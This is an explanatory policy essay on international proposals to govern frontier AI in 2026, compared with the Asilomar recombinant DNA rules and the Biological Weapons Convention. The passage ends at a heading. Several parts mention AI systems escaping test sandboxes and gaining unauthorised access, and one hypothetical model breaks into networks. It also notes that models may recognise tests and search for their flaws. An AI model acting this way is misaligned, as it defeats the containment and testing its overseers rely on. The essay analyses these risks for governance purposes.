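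Testing before deployment also comes too late for the problem the signatories describe. In their preamble, they mention AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A company could test every model before release and admit outside evaluators, but still run all its tests in a sandbox that a model could escape.

The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. This access gives governments without frontier developers a practical reason to sign.

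States could probably achieve incident reporting soonest, because it requires little agreement about how models work. Somebody only has to notice that a model did something it should not have done, whereas setting a threshold requires governments to predict that some ability will be dangerous. The reports would also give the people who set thresholds some of the evidence they now lack.

Governments would still need to agree on what an incident is. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted fast and accurate systems for classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share newly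 found vulnerabilities. If "serious" means that somebody suffered harm, nobody has to report a model that leaves its sandbox and then does nothing, even though that report might be the most useful one because it would arrive before the damage.

The third demand is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This wording requires rather little. A government could explore the idea by commissioning a study, and the institution could enable verification by publishing test methods, without inspecting anything itself. Its power to convene states would only let it call meetings. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call does not specify the thresholds or create an agency or a mandatory testing regime. Governments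 would have to negotiate all of these.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told POLITICO that he would personally prefer a new UN body of that kind, but he left its form open so that reservations about the UN would not stop the initiative. Støre sees the UN's remit as wide and the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, as more focused places to advance the discussion.

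The comparison with the IAEA predates the Call. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar authority for superintelligence, which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment once a project passed a threshold of capability or computing resources. A month later Guterres spoke favourably of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The institution in the Call would have much less power over developers than the one OpenAI's leaders proposed, at least under the wording the signatories have agreed so far.

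Nuclear material is also easier to measure than AI capability. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a state's accounts, but a model's ability has no comparable unit, and the result may depend on who runs the test. An AI agency would first need a method of measurement that rival governments accept. An institution that only set standards could start developing one before anyone trusted it with inspections.

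### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

A hypothetical case shows how much remains to be decided. Suppose an American company trains a model that can break into a defended network without human help. The example includes EU law but leaves out the laws of individual countries.

Someone has to define this ability as a threshold before anyone can say the model has crossed it. The Call names no abilities and assigns no one to name them. There is no international duty at this point. The company may have a threshold in its own safety framework, but a competitor may have set a higher one.

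The company then tests the model. The signatories of the Call want this, and the company may have promised it in Seoul, but neither the Call nor such a promise is legally binding. EU law does require the company to evaluate the model and reduce serious risks if it puts the model on the European market and the model falls into the AI Act's top category.

Suppose the test succeeds and the model breaks into the company's practice network. Under the Call, governments should share reports of serious safety incidents, but a test that stays inside the sandbox hardly counts as one. The company could withhold the result from every foreign government without violating the Call.

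An independent evaluator might discover the same ability if it gets access, which can depend on a government as well as the company. FBC News reports that the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026. During such a block, even a willing company and a competent evaluator cannot do what the signatories want.

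Other governments might hear of the result anyway, but the institution that would convene them does not exist. Any government can invite others to a meeting, but the United States can decline to come. The company might also dispute the finding, for instance by arguing that the practice network was badly defended, and nobody has the authority to settle that argument.

If states meet, they can compare their test results and warn hospitals and power companies. They can ask the company to hold the model back, or use their own laws to keep it off their markets. The Call gives them no power to order anything. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

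Finally, the company releases the model to customers, and the model breaks into a real network. Governments should now share a report of the break-in. If the AI Act covers the model, the developer must report a serious incident to the European Commission, but no rule requires the Commission to tell Kenya or Singapore.

All the legal duties in this case come from the EU. The Call's signatories might answer that they wanted only to open a negotiation, and that a meeting is a sensible first response to something nobody understands. This is a reasonable defence, because a rule that triggers a meeting lets governments decide how to respond once they know more about the model. It is also easier to accept than a rule that triggers a ban. The main drawback is delay, since a company can release a model in a day and governments may take weeks to agree on a response. Drafters could reduce this problem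 by requiring the developer to withhold the model until the meeting ends, but that would be a temporary pause.

### What the UN already has

The closest matches to the "existing international mechanisms" that the signatories mention are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting open to all UN members. The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025.

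The panel, which Bengio co-chairs, published its first thematic brief on the day of the Call's launch. The brief covers AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres welcomed both texts. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that he encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, and said that the world cannot afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". On 16 September, five days before the launch, he had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats.

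The panel could advise an institution on which abilities should have a threshold and how reliable the tests for them are. But it has no right to enter a laboratory or demand test results, so it depends on published work and what developers choose to share.

The Dialogue could do some of the convening. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, according to Vindobona. A meeting that large is useful for hearing from countries that were never invited to the smaller ones, but it is poorly suited to deciding within days what to do about a particular model. An institution would probably need a small standing committee for urgent cases, and states would then argue over its membership.

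Neither mechanism can verify anything. The people who know how to test frontier models work in companies, private evaluation groups and the national institutes formed around the Bletchley and Seoul summits. An institution could borrow these testers long before it had its own, but the institutes answer to their governments, and a state might not trust results from a rival's testers.

### The scientists' letter of 13 October

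The 400 or so scientists, from 34 countries, first want organisations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt "high-assurance" containment standards for test environments immediately, while governments work on formal oversight. High assurance means that a developer must have strong evidence that containment will hold. According to FBC News, the scientists also want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They consider voluntary commitments insufficient.

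The scientists' demand for initial isolation fills the gap in the Call's first demand, because developers would have to isolate a model before anyone had tested it. Drafters would need a capability threshold, or some other test, only to decide when a developer may connect the model to outside networks. The scientists want independent oversight, which suggests that the developer should not make this decision alone.

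Strict isolation could make tests of AI models safer but also somewhat less informative. Companies increasingly sell models as agents that browse websites, run software and handle other people's data. In an isolated laboratory, developers have to train and test these agents on copies of the outside world, which leave out much of what the agents will meet later. Releasing agents from isolation gradually, with each new connection depending on earlier results, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

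A public registry would let outsiders learn from each failure and see which companies have many. But a company that expects bad headlines has a motive to call an incident minor, and a detailed report may show attackers a weakness that nobody has repaired. The scientists said the registry should "eventually" become public, which would allow a confidential period for repairs. Someone other than the company should decide how long that period lasts.

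The letter is narrower than the Call because it concentrates on cyber-capable systems and has little bearing on, for example, a model that helps a customer design a pathogen. It is also much more specific about what a laboratory should do. An engineer can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet, but not whether a company's safety procedures are "transparent" enough.

### The October meeting and the Paris text

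On 28 October Stubb and Støre held an online meeting on how to continue, where Austria presented its bid for a UN centre. Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026) cites the Norwegian government as saying that leaders from 31 countries took part, while Vindobona gives the figure as "nearly 30". Neither figure is a count of signatories, because attending did not amount to endorsement.

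The result was modest. Støre said there was a consensus that governments cannot ignore warnings about AI's risks. Experts from interested states would next study how to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Romania offered to contribute expertise, for example in thematic groups.

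Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal. He wants interested countries to start a pilot programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses. He modelled it on aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes. According to The Independent Singapore, the pilot would develop and test secure ways to share information before countries moved to a wider framework.

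A pilot suits the current state of knowledge because a dozen countries could try a definition of "incident" for a year, see which incidents it misses and change it without amending a treaty. Its weakness is again membership, since the companies with the most to report are mainly American and Chinese. A participating government could ask companies to report incidents that affect its territory, but it would learn little about what happens inside their laboratories.

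President Emmanuel Macron of France held the next meeting on 9 November, partly in Paris and partly online, with about 50 participants. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Seven companies also took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Stubb-Støre Call, the Seoul company commitments and the Security Council meeting as groundwork. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, companies and civil society groups signed it, but the only states that did were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

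ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes a commitment by governments, developers and researchers to create a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will also improve early warning of serious incidents and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

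Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. An interruption mechanism is useful while the model runs on the developer's own computers, but it is of little help once somebody has stolen the weights or the developer has published them. It therefore complements isolation but cannot replace it.

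Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers who want to report systemic risks. These could be valuable because employees know about tests that their company decides not to publish. Policymakers also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Liability helps lawmakers who do not understand a technology because it leaves the developer, who knows more, to predict which design will fail. But a company can pay only what its assets and insurance cover, and a court in one country may have trouble collecting from a company in another.

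The French presidency presented the text as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. This is generous, since companies and governments had already jointly supported safety testing at Bletchley, and 16 companies had made their own commitments in Seoul. The Paris text adds common reporting formats and covers more of what happens after something goes wrong. It shares the older texts' main weakness, as the Élysée's communiqué contains neither a timetable nor sanctions (Libnanews, 2026).

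Britain and Norway followed with a bilateral statement on 12 November. Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway are to share best practices in testing, and the two governments will look for ways to make different national rules work together. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* says that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

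### The red lines deadline

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, and over 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions for AI, with robust means of enforcement. By mid-November 2026 governments had not done so and were still arguing at the UN about whether AI needs a new body, so they are very unlikely to meet the deadline.

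A red line forbids something outright, such as putting an AI system in charge of launching nuclear weapons, or building one that can copy itself without human permission. The nuclear ban is easier to write down because it concerns a decision by people, which a government can renounce without knowing how any model works. A ban on self-copying systems depends on what a model can do, so it needs a test and has the same problems as a capability threshold.

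Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council that countries could start with narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier capabilities. The weapons ban looks achievable because almost every government already rejects biological weapons, but for the same reason it would change few governments' behaviour. It would also do nothing about a model that escapes by accident.

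### The European and American objections

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act is sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. Unlike the Call, the Act is law, has a regulator, and applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Its rules may also affect products elsewhere, because developers would rather not build a separate model for Europe.

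Virkkunen's argument is much weaker for containment. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only where there is a connection with the European market, and a model can escape from a laboratory in California before its developer offers it to anyone in Europe. The EU also cannot inspect a Chinese company that ignores the European market. Virkkunen may have meant only that the EU needs no further law of its own. That would fit with the fact that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed a Call for common standards and perhaps a new institution.

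The United States objects to global rules as such. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi, and in February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the UN panel's members. The administration has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. There is a serious case for this position. A body in which every state has a vote could impose costs on American companies at the request of governments that bear none of them, and it would struggle to detect Chinese violations. Voluntary commitments can also be revised quickly when the technology changes.

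But a voluntary commitment can be abandoned as quickly as it was made, and people in other countries have no say in it even though a model that escapes can attack their networks. The United States does still work with other governments. Bessent joined the Paris meeting, and the administration restored British testers' early access to American models and began separate talks with China. Washington seems willing to cooperate on technical matters as long as it makes the decisions itself.

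Libnanews reports that after the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That position might suit the Americans. Under it, governments could share test methods and incident reports while keeping their own rules. They would learn more about the technology, but a developer could still move its riskiest work to the country with the loosest rules.

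The next opportunity for an agreement may be the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to make AI a priority in its discussions and to advance international standards. The United States and China are both members, and because the G20 works by consensus, either could block a text there. In Paris or New York, they could only decline to sign.

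## The Asilomar rules for recombinant DNA

The scientists who wanted developers to isolate frontier models at first and connect them later were proposing an approach biologists had tried fifty years earlier. Between 1974 and 1976, biologists wrote containment rules for recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes between species, before anyone had measured how dangerous it was. They ranked experiments by estimated risk, required stricter precautions for the riskier ones, and planned to relax the rules as evidence arrived. The first large relaxation came in 1978.

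Bernard Talbot, an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), explains the technique in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA found in bacteria, and joins to it a piece of DNA from another organism, such as a frog. The researcher then puts the plasmid, called the vector, into a bacterium, called the host, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less, so the result is an ordinary bacterium with a small amount of added DNA.

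The usual host was *Escherichia coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A harmful gene might therefore spread far from the laboratory.

### The 1974 pause

Scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy formed a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already dropped a plan to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the researchers requesting plasmids intended to do that same experiment.

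*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published in July 1974, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The paper also asked the NIH to set up an advisory body and called for an international meeting early the next year.

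The 11 signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed, although there were no inspectors to confirm this. The request was easy to comply with because it covered only two types of experiment and scientists would reconsider it at a planned meeting.

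### The Asilomar meeting

About 150 people met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California in February 1975, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and four lawyers. Nobody could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them and so taking at least a small risk, a problem the participant Philippe Kourilsky described in a remark quoted in *Trust in Science* (2017).

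The participants dealt with this by making containment part of the design of each experiment, so that a researcher could be wrong about the hazard without necessarily harming anyone. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They expected the estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted protection to be strictest at the start.

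The Asilomar rules sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. They postponed a few, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with more than 10 litres of any culture that could make harmful products.

The meeting also promoted a newer idea, biological containment. Besides keeping bacteria inside a room, researchers could breed bacteria that would die if they got out. Berg and colleagues thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that researchers test the weakened strains rigorously before relying on them. They also listed open questions, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Molecular biologists did not usually study such questions, so the statement called for joint work with specialists in infection and microbial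 ecology.

### From principles to a rulebook

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) advisory committee first met the day after the conference. Turning the conference's short statement into rules that a grant reviewer could apply took more than a year. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) recounts that a July 1975 draft drew many letters, most of them complaining that it was too lax. In December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. After a public hearing, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

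The guidelines specified four levels of physical containment:

- P1 is good practice in an ordinary microbiology laboratory.
- P2 adds safety cabinets for procedures likely to spray droplets into the air.
- P3 keeps the whole laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flows in rather than out.
- P4 confines all work to airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, inside an isolated facility.

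The drafters chose four levels of precaution, although one existing safety manual listed 31 combinations. They explained that nobody could assess the hazards accurately enough to justify finer distinctions.

Biological containment had three levels, named EK after *E. coli* strain K-12. EK1 combined K-12 itself, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut, with vectors that do not readily spread. EK2 required a weakened version that had passed laboratory tests of its survival. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

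Each permitted experiment required a specified level of physical containment and of biological containment. The table gives examples for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the fragments without knowing what each contains.

| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
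| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The rules were strictest for DNA from primates, because its genes might work in people and because primate tissue might carry viruses that infect people. They were less strict for DNA from primate embryos, which is less likely to contain such viruses. For plants and cold-blooded animals, the rules were stricter if the species made toxins.

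### One experiment in the scheme

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) uses bird DNA as an example. Suppose a researcher wants to isolate a chicken gene and copy it in *E. coli*.

She first checks the list of prohibited experiments, which includes the cases deferred at Asilomar and the deliberate release of any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment. Her experiment is allowed. She does not yet have the gene on its own, so she plans a shotgun experiment, which requires P3 and EK2.

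Her university's biohazards committee certifies her laboratory and the training of her staff. The NIH panel that judges the scientific merit of her grant application also independently assesses the hazard. If the committee and the panel disagree about the hazard, the question can go to the national advisory committee.

If she can purify the fragment to 99 per cent and show that it has no harmful genes, she may lower either kind of containment by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If she has to begin with the shotgun experiment, she can later pick out the bacterial colony that carries the chicken gene, analyse it thoroughly and ask the NIH for permission to continue at P2 with EK1.

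The containment level thus depended on things a reviewer could check before the experiment began, such as the species and the purity of the DNA, so nobody had to know what the new bacterium could do. But these facts were only a rough guide to danger. The guidelines also treated a step of physical containment as interchangeable with a step of biological containment, although nobody had measured whether the two were equal.

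### One in a hundred million

The guidelines set a numerical limit for EK2. Singer explains that the test measured how often a genetic marker carried on the vector survived outside specially designed laboratory conditions. *Appendix I* of a later edition states the limit as one in 10⁸, or one in a hundred million. If the vector is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, no more than one phage particle in 10⁸ may perpetuate the foreign DNA under conditions designed to represent the natural environment.

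Even a strict survival standard needed a limit on scale, because the risk depended on how many bacteria escaped. If a laboratory worker swallowed 1,000 bacteria that just met a limit of one in 10⁸, the foreign DNA would persist in roughly one such accident in 100,000. A 10-litre vat with a billion bacteria per millilitre contains 10¹³ bacteria, and if all of it leaked, about 100,000 of them could pass on the foreign DNA.

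Researchers weakened the bacteria by, for instance, making them sensitive to sunlight and bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. By January 1977 the NIH had certified one phage, and one weakened strain with either of two plasmids. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system, so shotgun experiments with adult primate DNA were possible only in the few P4 facilities. The rules effectively required a safety technology that did not yet exist, and gave scientists who wanted to do those experiments a good reason to develop it.

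### How the rules were relaxed

Some of the evidence was available before the guidelines came out. In two 1975 studies, K-12 that people swallowed survived its passage through the gut but did not usually settle there. In at least one test of phage lambda, a common vector, a person swallowed 10¹¹ particles and researchers found none in the faeces.

Theory also gave reason for optimism, because foreign genes are usually a burden and bacteria that carry them should grow more slowly than their competitors. The National Institutes of Health calculated that a strain growing 10 per cent more slowly would fall from 90 per cent of a population to one in a million in 207 generations, or about eight days if each generation took an hour. The argument fails where the foreign gene is useful to the bacterium, such as a gene for antibiotic resistance in a patient taking antibiotics.

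In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence. They reached a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. The consensus did not cover other organisms, and the NIH held separate meetings on viruses and plant pathogens.

The revised guidelines of December 1978 lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. They also let anyone propose further changes. The NIH published each proposal for comment at least 30 days before a public meeting, and the committee voted on it. Talbot counts a revision about every three months after that.

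The NIH also paid for experiments on the risks. In one of the best known, published in 1979, researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* K-12. Mice that ate or were injected with the bacteria did not become infected. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm.

When experiments under strict containment cause no known harm, the organisms may be harmless or the containment may be working. After 1978, many experiments moved to ordinary laboratories and still caused no known harm, which was stronger evidence that the organisms were harmless.

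### Who had to follow them

The guidelines were not law. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that federal agencies could enforce them on researchers who received federal funds. Their authority covered most university laboratories but not private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The NIH later let companies submit their work voluntarily, and many did.

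Some cities acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA before. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few added restrictions.

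Britain wrote its own rules, known as the Williams Report, in 1976. Singer found them similar to the American ones, with somewhat stricter definitions of the lower physical containment levels and a less strict top level. The British did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025) describes how the rest of western Europe chose between the two. Advisers at the European Molecular Biology Organization compared them in detail and left each country to decide. A committee of the European Science Foundation recommended the British version. In January 1977 the foundation set up a liaison committee that also included representatives of the NIH and Canada's Medical Research Council. No treaty required any of this. Countries could accept small differences in their rules because they agreed on the basic method, and because a laboratory gained little by moving abroad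 to avoid having to use a safety cabinet.

### The criticisms

One common objection is that the scientists regulated themselves. The people who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments, and the NIH both funded the research and enforced the rules. The advisory committee originally had 14 members, all scientists. It then added a professor of government and a bioethicist. In 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee had to include two people from outside the institution.

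These changes address part of the objection, but they came after the main choices had been made. Few outsiders in 1974 could have identified the hazard, and the scientists publicised it even though this somewhat hindered their own work. Still, the members of the Cambridge board learned enough to reach a sensible decision within months, which suggests that lay people could have been useful earlier.

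Another objection is that the scientists chose too narrow a question. *A Controversy On Tape* (2025) notes that people were also asking whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of humans, while the Asilomar statement dealt with laboratory accidents. One reply is that a short meeting of biologists was competent to answer the safety question but had no special authority on the others. But most of the research then went ahead, so there was less pressure on anyone to answer those other questions.

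Asilomar also largely left out weapons. Rules enforced through research grants could hardly have stopped a secret military programme, and states had already negotiated a separate ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

The drafters admitted that the risk categories were also partly guesswork. They wrote that without data, the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but not known. In a footnote, they called the terms "characterized" and "free of harmful genes" "unavoidably vague". Their guesses turned out to be too cautious for most experiments. This was a reasonable error, because excessive caution delayed researchers and cost them money, and the NIH could correct it later. The approach would have been much harder to defend if the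 first mistake could have been irreversible.

### Mirror life

One worry is mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. Natural proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody can build one yet, but chemists already make mirror versions of individual proteins and pieces of DNA.

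In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not infect or digest it. It could still grow on nutrients that have no handedness. If it escaped, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had worked towards making mirror cells.

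"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended in 2024 that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in biological containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. This goes further than Asilomar, where participants let most experiments proceed behind barriers. Built-in containment can fail because a weakened strain can mutate, and someone could deliberately undo the weakening. Scientists working with ordinary recombinant bacteria could start in a strict laboratory and learn from small failures, but a single failure with a mirror bacterium might be enough to cause extraordinary harm.

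They also had time, since they thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Banning an experiment gives up little while nobody can do it, but deciding which earlier steps to stop is harder. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins, would make these molecules easier to produce but would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. In 2026 restraint still depends mainly on scientists and their funders, since no treaty specifically prohibits mirror organisms.

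### What carries over to AI

AI companies have already borrowed the laboratory principle of matching containment to estimated risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 set AI safety levels loosely modelled on biosafety levels, the successors to P1 to P4, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The practice of starting with strict rules and relaxing them when evidence supports it also suits AI, at least for testing new models.

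In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model, because the harm it can do depends on who uses it and for what. This counts against the comparison, because if they are right, a developer cannot classify a model the way the NIH classified chicken DNA. Their argument is strongest for misuse, where the same answer may help a student or an attacker. It is weaker for a model that breaks out of a test environment, where the danger comes largely from what the model can do and what it can access.

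The NIH also classified experiments before anyone did them. A compute threshold is a closer equivalent than a capability threshold, which applies only after testers have found the ability. Drafters could add other facts known before training, such as whether the developer plans to train the model to find security flaws. Like compute, these would be rough stand-ins for what the model can do, and they would need a quick procedure for revision. The NIH took two and a half years to make the first major revision to its guidelines, and only then began to revise them every few months.

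Biological containment is much harder to apply to AI. The K-12 strain of E. coli only had to copy DNA in a dish, so researchers could weaken it in other ways and still use it. A frontier model is valuable for general abilities, such as writing software and pursuing a task over many steps, which would also help it escape a sandbox. Developers can remove some dangerous knowledge from the training data, but a model weakened enough to be harmless outside the laboratory may not be worth building.

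AI containment also has no equivalent of the one-in-10⁸ standard. Researchers could expose billions of identical bacteria to the same conditions and count the survivors. Unlike bacteria, a model may recognise a test and search for a flaw in it.

The institutions doing the research also differ. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg argued that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. He was not writing about AI, but private companies now build nearly all frontier models. These companies do not depend on research grants, so a government cannot make them comply by threatening to withhold money, as the NIH did. It would need legislation, which Congress failed to pass for recombinant DNA.

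Laboratory containment also depends on the organism staying in the laboratory. The 1976 guidelines prohibited deliberate release, which few researchers needed at the time. By February 2025, organisms intended for use beyond conventional containment were one of the main themes of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar. AI developers have faced the same problem from the start, because they build most models for release to customers.

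## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans all biological weapons without listing the organisms it covers. States wrote it before genetic engineering existed, and it still applies to organisms that nobody could have made at the time. It has nearly 190 parties but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped draft it, secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for nearly two decades afterwards.

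The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It supplemented the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of biological weapons but still allowed states to make and store them.

### A ban by purpose

Article I, in the text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), obliges each party never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" certain biological agents and toxins (poisons made by living things). The ban covers those "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

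Arms controllers call this wording the general purpose criterion. The drafters could have listed forbidden organisms, such as those that cause anthrax and plague. A list would have been easier to apply, but it would soon have been out of date. Biologists first moved genes between species with recombinant DNA in 1973, a year after the convention opened for signature. Nobody had to amend the treaty, because Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". In August 2026 the chair of the convention's working group drew attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A state that made such a virus as a weapon would breach Article I as it was written in 1971.

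The same sentence covers much of what Dario Amodei asked of the Security Council in September 2026, when he suggested a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States that have joined the convention may not develop these weapons by any method, and Article IV requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. A new agreement would add something only if it gave AI developers specific duties, such as testing whether a model can help a customer make a pathogen.

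Article I is vague in two places. It sets no quantities, so each party decides how much anthrax its vaccine research needs. Its list of forbidden activities begins with "develop" and does not mention research, so a state may study a dangerous organism, but the treaty does not define when research becomes development.

### When the same laboratory is lawful

The Biological Weapons Convention allows a government laboratory to grow anthrax bacteria for vaccine research, as long as the amount fits that purpose. The laboratory could, for example, dry the spores and spray them into a sealed chamber with monkeys inside to test whether a new vaccine protects against inhaled spores.

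Now suppose the same scientists use the same tank and chamber to learn how to spread the spores over a city. Their work is unlawful from the start of development, before anyone builds a bomb. A visitor might see no difference between the two laboratories. Other clues could reveal the purpose, such as far more spores than the vaccine tests require, no records of vaccinated animals, or a machine for filling munitions. But a government could keep the machine in another town, and could change the laboratory's purpose without changing its equipment.

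Governments also disagree about real cases. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts. American officials said the work was lawful because they were studying the threat in order to defend against it. Critics replied that the exception for protective purposes covers agents and toxins but not weapons. Both readings have some support in the text, and no court or agency has the job of choosing between them.

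### Why the negotiators left out verification

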